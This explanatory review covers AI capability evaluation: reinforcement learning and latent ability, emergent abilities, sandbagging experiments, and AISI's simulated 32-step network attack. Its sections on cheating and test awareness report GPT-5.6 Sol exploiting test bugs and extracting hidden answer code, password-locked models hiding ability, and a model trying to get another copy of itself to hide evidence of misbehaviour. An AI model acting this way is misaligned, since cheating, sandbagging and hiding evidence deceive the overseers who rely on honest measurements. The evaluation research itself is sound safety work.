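### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards makes a model more likely to succeed at problems whose answers can be checked. Since 2025, researchers have argued about whether it teaches the model to solve new problems or only makes it more reliable on problems it already solved occasionally. If it only makes the model more reliable, testers could discover most of what the model will be able to do afterward by giving it enough tries before this training.

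Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after this training on mathematical, programming and visual problems. The trained models did better with one try per problem. With tens or hundreds of tries, the untrained "base" models caught up and then overtook them. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, later found the same pattern in a model with 7 billion parameters. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, it solved these shares at least once:

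| Tries per problem | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64.5% | 77.5% |
| 4 | 83.8% | 84.6% |
| 16 | 90.8% | 88.3% |
| 256 | 96.2% | 93.0% |

Yue and colleagues concluded that the training made models find familiar solutions more often and lose some of the rarer ones. They also found that the base model was already fairly likely to write the trained model's solutions, although they checked this on only two problems. Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's worked solutions, did let a model solve problems it couldn't solve before.

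Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, replied that base models often reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. When they counted only answers with correct reasoning, the trained model did better than the base model at every number of tries up to 1,024. But another language model judged most of the reasoning, so the result depends on how accurate its judgments were. Yue and colleagues had also checked for lucky guesses, and found that the base model had produced at least one sound solution to 24 of the 25 very hard problems it solved in one test. They found the same crossover in programming, where a guess almost never passes all the tests. Guessing therefore probably explains only part of the base models' advantage.

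Chen and colleagues explain the decline differently. In typical training, the model tries each problem eight times per round. If it succeeds once, its chance per try is roughly one in eight, which makes its chance of at least one success in 256 tries almost 100%. More training on that problem can't raise the 256-try figure, but it can make the model's answers less varied, so that the model loses rare solutions to other problems. Chen and colleagues followed the problems that the base model had failed 256 times in a row. Some became solvable during ordinary training, but a larger number of other problems stopped being solvable. When they trained the model only on problems it had just failed in all eight tries, it solved more problems on difficult tests in 256 tries than the base model did.

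This is evidence that reinforcement learning can extend the range of problems a model solves, but failing a problem 256 times doesn't prove that a model couldn't solve it. A model with a 0.1% chance of success per try would fail all 256 tries about 77% of the time. Some of the apparently new abilities may be ones the model already had but very rarely showed.

Under common reinforcement learning methods, a model learns little from problems it never solves. These methods reward each attempt by comparing it with other attempts at the same problem, so if all of them fail, there is nothing to reinforce. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, addressed this by first showing models a teacher's worked solutions to a few problems at the edge of their ability. Across five models, the share of problems solved within 256 tries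 then rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. The gain can't all be due to reinforcement learning, since the teacher supplied some of the missing ideas.

It is also hard to tell a new ability from a more reliable one when a task has many steps. A model that gets each step of a ten-step task right half the time will complete the whole task about once in 1,000 tries. If training raises its success on each step to 95%, it will complete the task 60% of the time. The model could already do each step, but testers would almost never have seen it complete the task before. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) defends a view of this kind, in which training on solvable sub-tasks builds complex reasoning that the base model lacked. By contrast, *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reports that training changed which answers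 a model gave but not how it represented arithmetic errors internally.

The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) suggests that training mostly improves reliability on tasks the base model can already do, and may produce new behaviour on tasks just beyond its ability. That fits the results above, but most of those results come from small models and fairly short training runs, and Yue and colleagues suggest that training on a larger scale might go further. Giving a base model many tries may therefore not reveal everything it could do after a leading company's training.

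### When the model cheats

METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 shows that scoring rules can matter as much as the harness. The model cheated more often than any public model that METR had tested with the same harness. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, for example, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In its report, METR (2026) gives three estimates of the model's 50% time horizon:

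| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | – |

The rule for scoring cheating can change a model's measured success rate a lot. Suppose a model attempts a long task ten times. It succeeds honestly three times, fails honestly twice and cheats five times. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure and 80% if it counts as success. If the tester discards the cheating attempts, the rate is 60%, or three out of five.

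The honest success rate could be anywhere between 30% and 80%, depending on how the five attempts would have gone without cheating. Discarding them assumes that they would have gone like the others. The resulting estimate is too high if the model cheats mainly when it is stuck, and too low if it cheats because cheating is quicker. In METR's test, discarding the cheating attempts also removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide.

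By METR's usual rule, the model is about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes. METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It concluded from OpenAI's other benchmark results and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals at software and research tasks. This is reasonable, but it means that METR's best judgment of the model rested largely on evidence from outside its own test. (OpenAI had the right to review the report before publication, though METR says it changed no conclusions as a result.)

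METR also thinks the wording of tasks and prompts affects how often a model cheats, so evaluators could repeat the doubtful tasks with clearer rules and without the known bugs. If the model cheated less often, the three estimates would be closer together.

### Hiding a known ability and trying to recover it

Testers rarely know how much ability they have missed. Greenblatt and colleagues created a case where they did know by hiding an ability in a model. They trained the model to answer as well as it could when the prompt contained a password, and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the full ability without the password. Because the password still unlocked the full ability, they could measure how much they had failed to recover.

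Further training on correct examples recovered most of the hidden performance. Tasks with long answers, such as writing code, often needed only one example, while multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred. Training on one subject usually restored performance on others too, even when each subject had a different password. Training on poor examples recovered only part of the ability, however many examples the testers used.

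When the testers had no examples and could only grade the model's own answers, reinforcement learning often worked, but less reliably. It needs the model to succeed occasionally. On mathematics, the locked model imitated such a weak model that it rarely produced a correct solution, and training recovered much less. This is a problem for testing systems that surpass people, since nobody may be able to write good examples for them to learn from.

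These models were in some ways easy cases, because Greenblatt and colleagues had added the lock late, in a short period of further training. When they built small models with the lock from the start, unlocking them took two to four times as much data.

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, set two teams against each other in an exercise on sandbagging, which means concealing one's true ability. One team prepared five versions of a model with 70 billion parameters. Two versions underperformed on some tests unless they received a password. The other three performed normally but had odd habits, such as using too many double negatives, to mislead the second team, which had to identify the underperforming versions.

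In 160 hours of work without training the models, the testers classified only one of the five models correctly. They missed one of the two underperforming models and wrongly flagged all three normal ones. After another 80 hours, in which they could train the models, they got two of five right, slightly fewer than random guessing would get on average.

Yet training on just one correct demonstration of the test task restored the full performance of every underperforming model. Training on other tasks did not recover the hidden performance. The demonstration sometimes improved the normal models too, so a higher score didn't prove that a model had been hiding anything. This matters to someone deciding whether to trust the model, but not to a tester measuring capability, who only wants the higher score.

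Training may have succeeded in these experiments partly because the locks were easy to undo. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) makes this criticism and describes models trained to keep withholding answers despite prompting and further training. If a method recovers an ability from a weak lock, we learn little about whether it would work on a more capable future model.

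### Can a model tell that it is being tested?

In these experiments, people set the models up to hide abilities. A model might also underperform without being set up to, for instance because it recognises a test and a low score serves a goal it acquired in training. Taylor and colleagues cite earlier studies in which advanced models recognised that they were being evaluated, behaved differently as a result, and could adjust their performance to match a weaker system. These abilities could let a model underperform deliberately, and some studies also found strategic deception in artificial scenarios. These studies don't show that models routinely hide their abilities in ordinary tests.

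Evaluators see models recognising tests. METR reports that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned about the evaluation environment and showed considerable awareness of its situation. According to the news site Forkast, the testing organisation Apollo Research found that the model mentioned possibly being in an alignment test in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. The newer model may have recognised fewer tests, or it may have written down its suspicions less often.

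Reading a model's written reasoning is the simplest check, and it works best if developers haven't trained the model to make that reasoning look good. METR praises OpenAI for avoiding such training, because it could teach a model to conceal its intentions. Testers can also use a probe, a simple statistical tool that searches the model's internal activity for signs of deception. In Taylor and colleagues' exercise, probes did better than reading transcripts, but the normal models' odd habits caused false alarms.

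Evaluators can also compare the model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in everyday use, where it has less reason to suspect an evaluation. OpenAI monitors its staff's use of its models and shared some incidents with METR, including some in which GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour. METR finds it reassuring that OpenAI caught such behaviour. But if a later model showed much less of it, METR would worry that the model had learned to avoid detection, and an ordinary test before release couldn't show whether it had.

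### Estimating the remaining gap

Testers can estimate how much ability a test still misses by plotting the score against the effort spent on elicitation. If the score is still rising when they stop, they have probably missed a good deal. If it has levelled off, they may be near the limit of their method.

A curve that levels off as reasoning effort rises is good evidence about the method that produced it, but it can't rule out a better method. In ARC Prize's tests of Astra with the Standard harness, going from low to medium reasoning effort added 21 points, and the next three steps added about 16, 5 and 3. A tester who saw only those scores might have put the model's limit at around 70%, but it scored 99.9% with a different harness.

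It therefore helps to have several teams test the same model separately. If they reach similar scores using different methods, they are less likely to have missed an easy improvement. If one team scores much higher, the others have missed something, and the leading team may have too.

Evaluators can also test their methods on models with a known hidden ability. Suppose a model is locked so that it scores 10% without a password and 60% with it. If a team without the password raises the score to 50%, it has recovered 40 of the 50 hidden points, or 80%. This figure is useful for comparing methods, but how well it estimates what the team would miss in an ordinary model depends on how closely the artificial lock resembles whatever holds an ordinary model back.

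Retesting old models with new methods gives a more realistic estimate. OpenAI's two settings raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games by 25 points without changing the model, so the first test had missed at least that much. To find out how much tests usually miss, evaluators would need to retest every old model and report even the scores that hardly changed, because companies are more likely to publish a score that tripled.

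## Do abilities appear suddenly as models grow?

A language model's loss falls smoothly as training compute grows, but its scores on some tasks seem to stay near zero and then rise sharply. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) cites a benchmark on which a model with 6 billion parameters scored 1%, one with 13 billion scored 8%, and one with 175 billion scored 80%. Since 2022 researchers have argued about whether such jumps come from the models or from the way people score them.

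### The claim of 2022

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent "if it is not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". As training compute increases, the score on such an ability stays near the level of random guessing up to a critical scale, then rises well above it. The paper argues that nobody could have predicted this rise by extending the trend from smaller models.

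They collected dozens of examples from published results. In most of them, the model saw a few solved examples in its instructions and got no further training for the task. Here are some of the scales at which scores first left chance level:

| Task | Model | Training compute (operations) | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 2 × 10²² | 13 billion |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | GPT-3 | 3 × 10²³ | 175 billion |
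| MMLU (a subset of the subjects) | Chinchilla | 5 × 10²³ | 70 billion |
| Word in Context | PaLM | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 540 billion |

Results on Word in Context, a test of whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences, had already misled experts. The largest GPT-3 did no better than chance when given one solved example, and its developers suspected that its architecture or training objective was the cause. They suggested training a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. Google's PaLM later beat chance with a design much like GPT-3's and about eight times the compute.

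Wei and colleagues noted that the scale at which an ability appears can differ between models. Chinchilla beat chance on MMLU with a quarter of the parameters of Gopher, an earlier model trained with similar compute. On 14 other tasks, a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance where models with 137 and 175 billion had failed, perhaps because it had better training data. They also noted that many abilities improve smoothly with scale, and that no model they looked at beat chance on some tasks.

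*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) lists several competing definitions of "emergent", one of which covers anything a model can do without explicit training for it. A model could acquire such an ability gradually, so the dispute over suddenness concerns only the narrower definition.

### How scoring can produce a jump

A year later, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo published the best-known reply, *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* They argued that a model's chance of getting each token right may improve smoothly while the published score jumps, because the score gives no credit for partly correct answers.

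The earlier example of a ten-step task shows how. If mistakes are independent, the chance of a fully correct answer is the chance per step raised to the tenth power:

| Accuracy per step | Average steps right, out of 10 | Fully correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.8 | 8 | 11% |
| 0.9 | 9 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 9.5 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 9.9 | 90% |

Suppose an answer has ten steps and scores only if every step is right. Raising the accuracy per step from 0.5 to 0.8 adds three correct steps on average but only about 11 points to the score, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.99 adds fewer than two correct steps and about 80 points. The effect grows with the length of the answer. With 50 steps, a model with an accuracy of 0.9 per step would get about 0.5% of answers fully right, and one with 0.99 would get about 60%.

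Schaeffer and colleagues connect this to the loss. If the loss on each token is ℓ, the model gives the correct token a probability of e^(−ℓ), so for an answer of L tokens:

$$P(\text{all correct}) \approx \left(e^{-\ell}\right)^{L} = e^{-L\ell}$$

As accuracy per step rises from 0.8 to 0.9 to 0.95, the loss falls from about 0.22 to 0.11 to 0.05, roughly halving each time. A steady fall in the loss can therefore raise the score on ten-step answers from 11% to 35% to 60%.

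Small tests make the rise look even sharper. On a 100-question test, a model with an accuracy of 0.5 per step would score zero about 91% of the time, and a reader would conclude that it couldn't do the task at all.

A shortage of large models has a similar effect. In the example at the start of this section, no model lay between 13 and 175 billion parameters. On the log-odds scale of the item response model, the first step, from 1% to 8%, is a gain of about 2.2 units over roughly one doubling of model size. The second, from 8% to 80%, is a gain of about 3.8 units over nearly four doublings. By that measure, the model family improved about half as fast per doubling during the apparent jump as before it. (The log-odds scale is itself a convention, as the earlier discussion of unequal units explained, and a score of 1% is hard to measure precisely.)

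### Three tests of the scoring argument

Schaeffer and colleagues first tested their argument on two arithmetic tasks, multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers. They used four models from the GPT-3 family, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters. When only a fully correct answer counted, scores on the longer answers jumped as the models grew. The researchers then rescored the same outputs by counting the tokens they would have to change, add or delete to correct each answer, and the improvement became smooth. With a larger set of questions, even the smallest models got more answers fully right than expected by chance. Accuracy also fell with answer length roughly as the formula predicts.

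The second test used other people's reports of emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 language tasks. Over 92% of the reports involved one of two scoring rules. One gives credit only if the output matches the expected text exactly, and the other only if the model gives its highest probability to the correct option. This share is hard to interpret without knowing how often BIG-Bench uses each rule, because if these are the two most common rules, they would account for the most reports anyway. More direct evidence came from Google's LaMDA models. Their jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared under the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the right answer.

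Finally, the team deliberately produced jumps in image models, where nobody had reported any. One family of small networks compressed and reconstructed photographs, and their average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When the team instead counted only reconstructions with an error below a chosen cutoff, an "ability" to reconstruct images suddenly appeared. They got the same effect with handwritten characters by giving credit only if a network classified several in a row correctly.

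These tests show that scoring alone can create a jump, and that it did so in some well-known cases, but not that it explains every jump. In an article by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), Schaeffer said the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". The paper is more careful, and states that nothing in it should be read as a claim that language models cannot have emergent abilities.

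Wei and colleagues had anticipated much of the argument. They warned that exact matching could disguise gradual improvement, and found that the loss on six emergent BIG-Bench tasks improved even in small models whose scores were still near chance. But they considered this explanation incomplete because they couldn't use it to predict the scale at which a score would start to rise, and because some jumps occurred on classification tasks, which have no long chain of steps.

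### A simulated attack with 32 steps

A current example comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI built a simulated attack on a company's computer network and called it The Last Ones. The attack has 32 steps, from scouting the network to taking it over, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported these results for the two best models:

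| Model | Average steps completed, out of 32 | Full completions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | none |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 22 | 3 of 10 runs |

Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, so the ability appeared with that model if only full completions count. But the average number of steps it completed was about 38% higher than that of a model that already got halfway through.

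An adapted version of the ten-step calculation can test whether the two measures are consistent. If every step is equally hard and a run ends at the first failure, an average of 16 steps implies a success rate of about 95.3% per step, and an average of 22 implies about 97.6%, which is half the failure rate. On the same assumptions, Opus 4.6 should have finished about 22% of its runs and Mythos Preview about 46%. Both did worse, but ten runs are too few to rule out the assumptions, because a model with a 22% chance of finishing would fail ten times in a row about 9% of the time.

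The steps probably aren't equally hard, though. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes them as falling into nine milestones, including stealing credentials, moving between machines and reverse engineering software. If a late milestone is much harder than the rest, the average number of steps completed can rise smoothly while models never finish, and then models can start finishing often once they get past that milestone.

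A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished the attack in 6 of 10 runs. Although the increase from 3 to 6 could easily be luck, the newer version was probably more capable, because in 3 of 10 runs it also finished a second simulated attack that no model had finished before. AISI points out that capability can jump notably without the release of a new model.

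The average number of steps completed also separates weaker models from each other. In July, AISI found that GLM-5.2, a model whose parameters are public, got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5 had. Counting only full completions would have given Opus 4.5 a zero, the same score as a model that never got past the first step.

These results compare successive products that may differ in many ways besides size, so they are better evidence about scoring than about the effects of model size. The limit on how much text a model can produce also affects the results. AISI stopped each run at 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview was still making progress near that limit, so some of the runs counted as failures might have succeeded with a higher one.

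### When only complete success counts

The goal of the simulated attack is to steal data from a protected database. An attacker who completes 22 of the 32 steps may do some damage but doesn't get the data. A program with one wrong line may not run, and nobody can use a proof with one invalid step. For tasks like these, all-or-nothing scoring measures what people care about, and a sudden rise in the score means a sudden change in what people can use the model for.

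Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the best way to score depends on what people want. Their argument is more useful as advice to add a smoother measure. AISI counted completed steps, so it could see models getting closer to finishing before any of them did, which a record of completions alone would not have shown.

Partial credit works less well when a task has no natural steps, or when one missing idea blocks everything else. For example, a mathematician who has proved nine of the ten lemmas needed for a proof may be a day from finishing, or the remaining lemma may contain the whole difficulty.

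### Thresholds in the loss

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found some jumps in ability that remained even when the scoring was smooth. This suggests that harsh scoring isn't the only cause.

"Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective" compared more than 30 models by their loss instead of their size. The models had 300 million to 32 billion parameters and were trained on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. A small model trained for a long time can reach the same loss as a larger one trained more briefly, and in these experiments models with the same loss got about the same scores. On 8 of the 12 test sets, scores improved steadily from the start as the loss fell. Scores on the other four stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2. Those four were MMLU, a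 Chinese exam called C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of a set of mathematical word problems.

For the two exams, the researchers also measured the probability the model assigned to the correct option. This measure has no cutoff, so it would pick up even a slight preference for the right answer. It too stayed at chance until the loss was about 2.2 and then began to rise.

The Brier score did improve before the threshold, but Du and colleagues explain how this can happen without the model getting better at identifying correct answers. On a question with four options, a model that puts all its confidence in one option picked at random has an average Brier score of 1.5, where lower is better. A model that gives each option 25% scores 0.75, only because it is less overconfident. Reduced overconfidence could explain some of the smooth improvement that Schaeffer and colleagues saw in LaMDA's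 Brier scores, though their published charts alone don't show whether it does.

A threshold in loss can look like a threshold in size. Du and colleagues use a standard scaling law for models trained on the same amount of text:

$$\text{loss} = L_\infty + \left(\frac{N_0}{N}\right)^{\alpha}$$

N is the number of parameters, L∞ is the level below which the loss cannot fall, and N₀ and α are fitted constants. Suppose L∞ is 1.7, N₀ is 1 billion and α is 0.25. The loss is then 2.7 for a model with 1 billion parameters, 2.2 for one with 16 billion, and 1.95 for one with 256 billion. If an ability appears only once the loss reaches 2.2, every model with fewer than 16 billion parameters will score at chance, even though the loss falls steadily as models grow.

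This is good evidence that some thresholds are not a product of scoring. It is weaker evidence for sudden jumps, because Du and colleagues found that scores began to improve once the loss fell below 2.2 and then climbed gradually. They tested the smoother measures only on the two exams, so the scoring argument may still apply to the word problems, where the answer must match exactly.

It's also unclear what the models learned at the threshold. Other research suggests that models begin to do well on MMLU when they learn how to answer multiple-choice questions. In that case, the models might have learned the format at the threshold and had much of the knowledge already. Du and colleagues partly answer this by pointing out that scores on RACE, a reading test with a similar format, rose from the start. They suspect that the exams and word problems show a threshold because they are harder.

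A loss of 2.2 can't serve as a general warning level, because loss depends on the training text and on how the developer splits it into tokens. Du and colleagues also don't claim that there must be further thresholds at lower losses.

### Chance in training

The studies above mostly plot one model at each size. But training starts from random parameters and presents the text in random order, so a second run with the same settings can turn out differently. To see how much this matters, Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained small models hundreds of times in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025).

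In one experiment, researchers trained 200 models at each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, models either had learned a method that worked on longer numbers or did badly, with few in between. The chance that a model learned such a method mostly rose gradually with size.

To see how this can create a jump, suppose that successful runs score 90% and unsuccessful ones score 0%:

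| Model size | Share of runs that succeed | Average score | What a typical run scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 20% | 18% | 0% |
| Medium | 40% | 36% | 0% |
| Large | 60% | 54% | 90% |
| Very large | 80% | 72% | 90% |

A researcher who trains one model of each size will probably see scores jump from 0% to 90% at some size, and another researcher may see the jump at a different size. Averaging many runs at each size gives a smooth rise, but even where the average is 54%, no single model scores near that, because each model either has the ability or lacks it.

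Zhao and colleagues checked whether all-or-nothing scoring had created the two groups. The groups remained when they switched to a continuous measure, the loss on the worst token in each answer, which is evidence against the view that smooth scoring removes every jump. Some much smaller models also had the ability already, which is evidence against the view that an ability needs the scale at which it first shows up. There was still a minimum size, since no model with fewer than three layers could handle the longer numbers, and the successful group appeared abruptly at three.

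Training a large language model hundreds of times would cost too much, so for their next experiment the researchers took finished Qwen2.5 models, replaced the last part of each with random numbers, and retrained it on news text mixed with MMLU questions, 80 times for each mixture. When MMLU questions made up 5% of the mixture, nearly all the models with 0.5 billion parameters scored close to 0%. With the 10% mixture, some stayed near 0% and others reached 25% or more. With over 20%, all of them scored around 25% or higher. Models with 1.5 billion parameters all reached that level with the 10% mixture.

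The low group scored below the 25% expected from random guessing on MMLU because those models had failed to give a valid option. The experiment therefore mainly shows that chance can determine whether a model relearns the format. It is weaker evidence about whether a model acquires knowledge or reasoning.

In a third experiment, models learned to turn statements into questions, such as "My dog does bark" into "Does my dog bark?". The training sentences fitted both the real English rule, which depends on the structure of the sentence, and a simpler rule based on word order. The test sentences showed which rule each model had learned. With three layers, most models scored around 70% and followed neither rule consistently. Adding layers made the models more consistent. With six, most scored 100%, and a few scored 0% because they had learned the word-order rule.

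A company that trains one very large model gets one draw from such a distribution. If larger models nearly always succeed, as in most of these experiments, luck matters little for an ability that smaller models already show often. Luck matters more for an ability near the limit of what a model that large can learn. In that case, one model's failure is weak evidence that the next model of the same size will fail.

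### Sudden change during training

The comparisons so far have been between finished models, but an ability can also appear abruptly within a single training run. In small networks, researchers have been able to see what was changing inside the network.

The clearest case of a sudden gain is grokking, which Power and colleagues first described in 2022 in a small network that learned modular addition. In modular addition, numbers wrap around as on a clock, where five hours after 9 o'clock is 2 o'clock. The researchers train the network on some of the possible sums and test it on the rest. It soon memorises the training sums but does badly on the others. After a long period with little apparent change, its accuracy on the unseen sums rises sharply.

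Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how such a network adds. It turns each number into a rotation around a circle and combines the rotations. On a 12-hour clock, 9 is a rotation of 270 degrees and 5 is a rotation of 150 degrees. Together they make 420 degrees, which is a full turn plus 60 degrees, or 2 o'clock.

Once the researchers knew what the finished mechanism looked like, they could measure how much of it was present earlier in training, using what are called progress measures. They found that the mechanism grew gradually while the test score hardly moved. The network first memorised the training sums, then built the general method alongside the memorised answers, and finally removed those answers. The test score rose sharply late in this continuous process.

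Varma and colleagues later explained why networks end up using the general rotation method. Developers usually train networks with weight decay, which keeps shrinking the parameters. Memorising takes up more of the network with every additional example, while the rotation method takes up the same amount however many examples there are. With weight decay, the rotation method therefore gradually replaces memorising. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, notes that the researchers found two effects that this theory had predicted. One is that a network that has grokked goes back to memorising when it continues training on too few examples.

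Induction heads are an example from language models. An induction head is a small mechanism that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts that the token that followed it then will come next. If a story has mentioned "Marta Kowalczyk" once, the induction head helps the model continue with "Kowalczyk" the next time it reaches "Marta". This is one way a model learns from the text it is given without changing its parameters.

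*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) reported that these mechanisms form in a short window early in training, and that the model's ability to use earlier text improves sharply in the same window. No scheduled change in the training settings explained the timing, and the shift also occurred with different training text. The researchers compared the model's predictions on a passage from a novel before and after the shift. Afterward, the model was worse at predicting what followed a repeated token when it differed from what had followed that token earlier, as would be expected if the model had started to rely on repetition.

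In a simpler setting, *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) tracked progress with induction strength, which is the attention a mechanism gives to the correct earlier example minus the attention it gives to a wrong one. The mechanisms emerged as the loss suddenly dropped, after which the model got 99.99% of answers right. This evidence links the jump to a particular mechanism but doesn't show a long hidden build-up like the one in grokking.

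A change that looks abrupt can still be quite predictable to someone who understands its cause. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in a simplified network, the time until an induction head appears grows with the square of the length of the text the model reads at once, so doubling that length makes the wait about four times as long. The paper also reports that only three independent directions of change in the parameters account for the induction head's emergence.

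### Many small skills and one smooth curve

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes an explanation for how the overall loss can fall smoothly even if abilities appear abruptly. In this theory, a model learns a very large number of separate skills, called quanta, each of which it either has or lacks. According to the summary in *The semantic landscape paradigm for neural networks* (2023), networks learn the most useful skills first, and how often text requires a skill falls as a power law of the skill's place in that order.

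Suppose the second skill comes up a quarter as often as the first, the third a ninth as often, and the kth 1/k² as often. Suppose also that each use of a missing skill adds the same amount to the loss. The loss that remains after the model has learned n skills is proportional to the frequencies of all the others:

$$\text{remaining loss} \propto \sum_{k=n+1}^{\infty}\frac{1}{k^2} \approx \frac{1}{n}$$

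| Skills learned | Share of the avoidable loss that remains |
|---|---|
| 10 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 0.60% |
| 1,000 | 0.061% |

Each tenfold increase in the number of skills cuts the remaining loss to about a tenth. This is a power law, the same kind of smooth curve developers see when they train larger models, even though each skill on the list arrived all at once. The 100th skill accounts for only about 0.006% of the avoidable loss, too little to notice in the overall loss. But on a test made up entirely of tasks that need that skill, the score would jump from zero to full marks.

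The model may also explain why the ability to do complicated tasks can appear late and suddenly. If a task needs the 40th, 70th and 100th skills that an AI system learns, the system will fail the task until it has learned the 100th. Partial credit would show the earlier gains only if the evaluator knew which skills the task needed and could test them separately.

Michaud and colleagues confirmed the predicted curve on artificial data built from separate skills. For real language models, they grouped predictions that seemed to depend on the same skill and found that the groups' frequencies roughly followed the required pattern. They call this finding tentative. Schaeffer and colleagues called the theory a very interesting hypothesis that deserves more study. The two explanations are compatible, since some jumps could come from scoring and others from skills that a model learns abruptly.

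*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the simple version predicts well how fast the loss falls as models grow, but usually underestimates how fast it falls during training. A variant in which the time needed to reach a skill is proportional to its place in the order fits published results somewhat better. But if the kth skill comes up 1/k as often as the first, this variant wrongly predicts that larger models bring no power-law improvement. Different assumptions about skills can produce similar smooth curves, so a smooth loss curve is only weak evidence for any one of them.

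### From small networks to large models

Grokking occurs in different tasks and types of network. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, researchers have produced it outside arithmetic, and can cause or prevent it by changing the size of the parameters at the start of training. *Beyond Progress Measures* (2025) notes that researchers have also found it in networks other than transformers, the type behind language models, although some had suspected that it occurred only in transformers.

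The conditions for grokking are still unusual, because the network trains on the same small set of examples many times, until it has memorised them all. Du and colleagues point out that a large language model is normally far from memorising all its training text. But they suggest that it may have fitted particular patterns, such as the rules of addition, while it is still learning most of the rest. Something like grokking could then happen skill by skill, without visibly affecting the overall loss. This is plausible and would fit the model of many small skills, but nobody has observed it across the abilities that matter for safety.

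Progress measures are harder to carry over to other settings. Researchers usually derive them from the mechanism found in the fully trained model, then apply them to earlier stages of the same training. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes grokking as the setting where they have done this most completely. For modular addition, the mechanism uses trigonometry. But nobody has a comparable account of how a model plans an attack on a computer network, so researchers don't know which internal quantity to track.

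Researchers can repeat experiments on small networks hundreds of times and see the whole mechanism, but the abilities involved are trivial. Tests of the strongest models concern important abilities, but they rest on a handful of runs of a few models, and outsiders don't know how these models were trained. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a survey from October 2026, still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested.

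Most of this research also concerns pre-training, which accounts for a smaller share of progress than it once did. Du and colleagues' threshold doesn't cover changes in a model's abilities after pre-training. The newer version of Mythos Preview may have improved this way, but AISI doesn't say what changed between the two versions. If further training raised the success rate at each step of the attack, the scoring argument would explain much of the improvement. If it taught the model one technique it needed and had lacked, a smooth curve of earlier results would have given little sign of the improvement to come.

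## Can a jump be predicted before the larger model is trained?

Developers forecast a large model's performance by training smaller models in the same way, measuring them and extending the trend. Loss follows a steadier trend than task scores do, so forecasters usually predict the large model's loss from its training compute, then predict its score from that loss.

### From compute to loss to score

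A common formula for the first step is

$$L(C)=E+A\,C^{-a}$$

where L is the loss, C is the training compute, and E is the level below which the loss can't fall. Forecasters fit E, A and a to the results of the smaller models. For the second step, they can fit an S-shaped curve such as

$$\text{score}=g+\frac{1-g}{1+e^{\,k(L-L_0)}}$$

Here g is the score from random guessing, k sets the steepness of the curve, and L₀ is the loss at which a model's score is halfway between guessing and perfect.

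Suppose E is 1.7, A is 1 and a is 0.15, and we count compute in multiples of the smallest model's. Two tests have four options per question and the same steepness (k = 20), but L₀ is 2.0 for test X and 1.8 for test Y:

| Compute | Loss | Score on test X | Score on test Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.70 | 25% | 25% |
| 10 | 2.41 | 25% | 25% |
| 100 | 2.20 | 26% | 25% |
| 1,000 | 2.05 | 44% | 25% |
| 10,000 | 1.95 | 79% | 28% |

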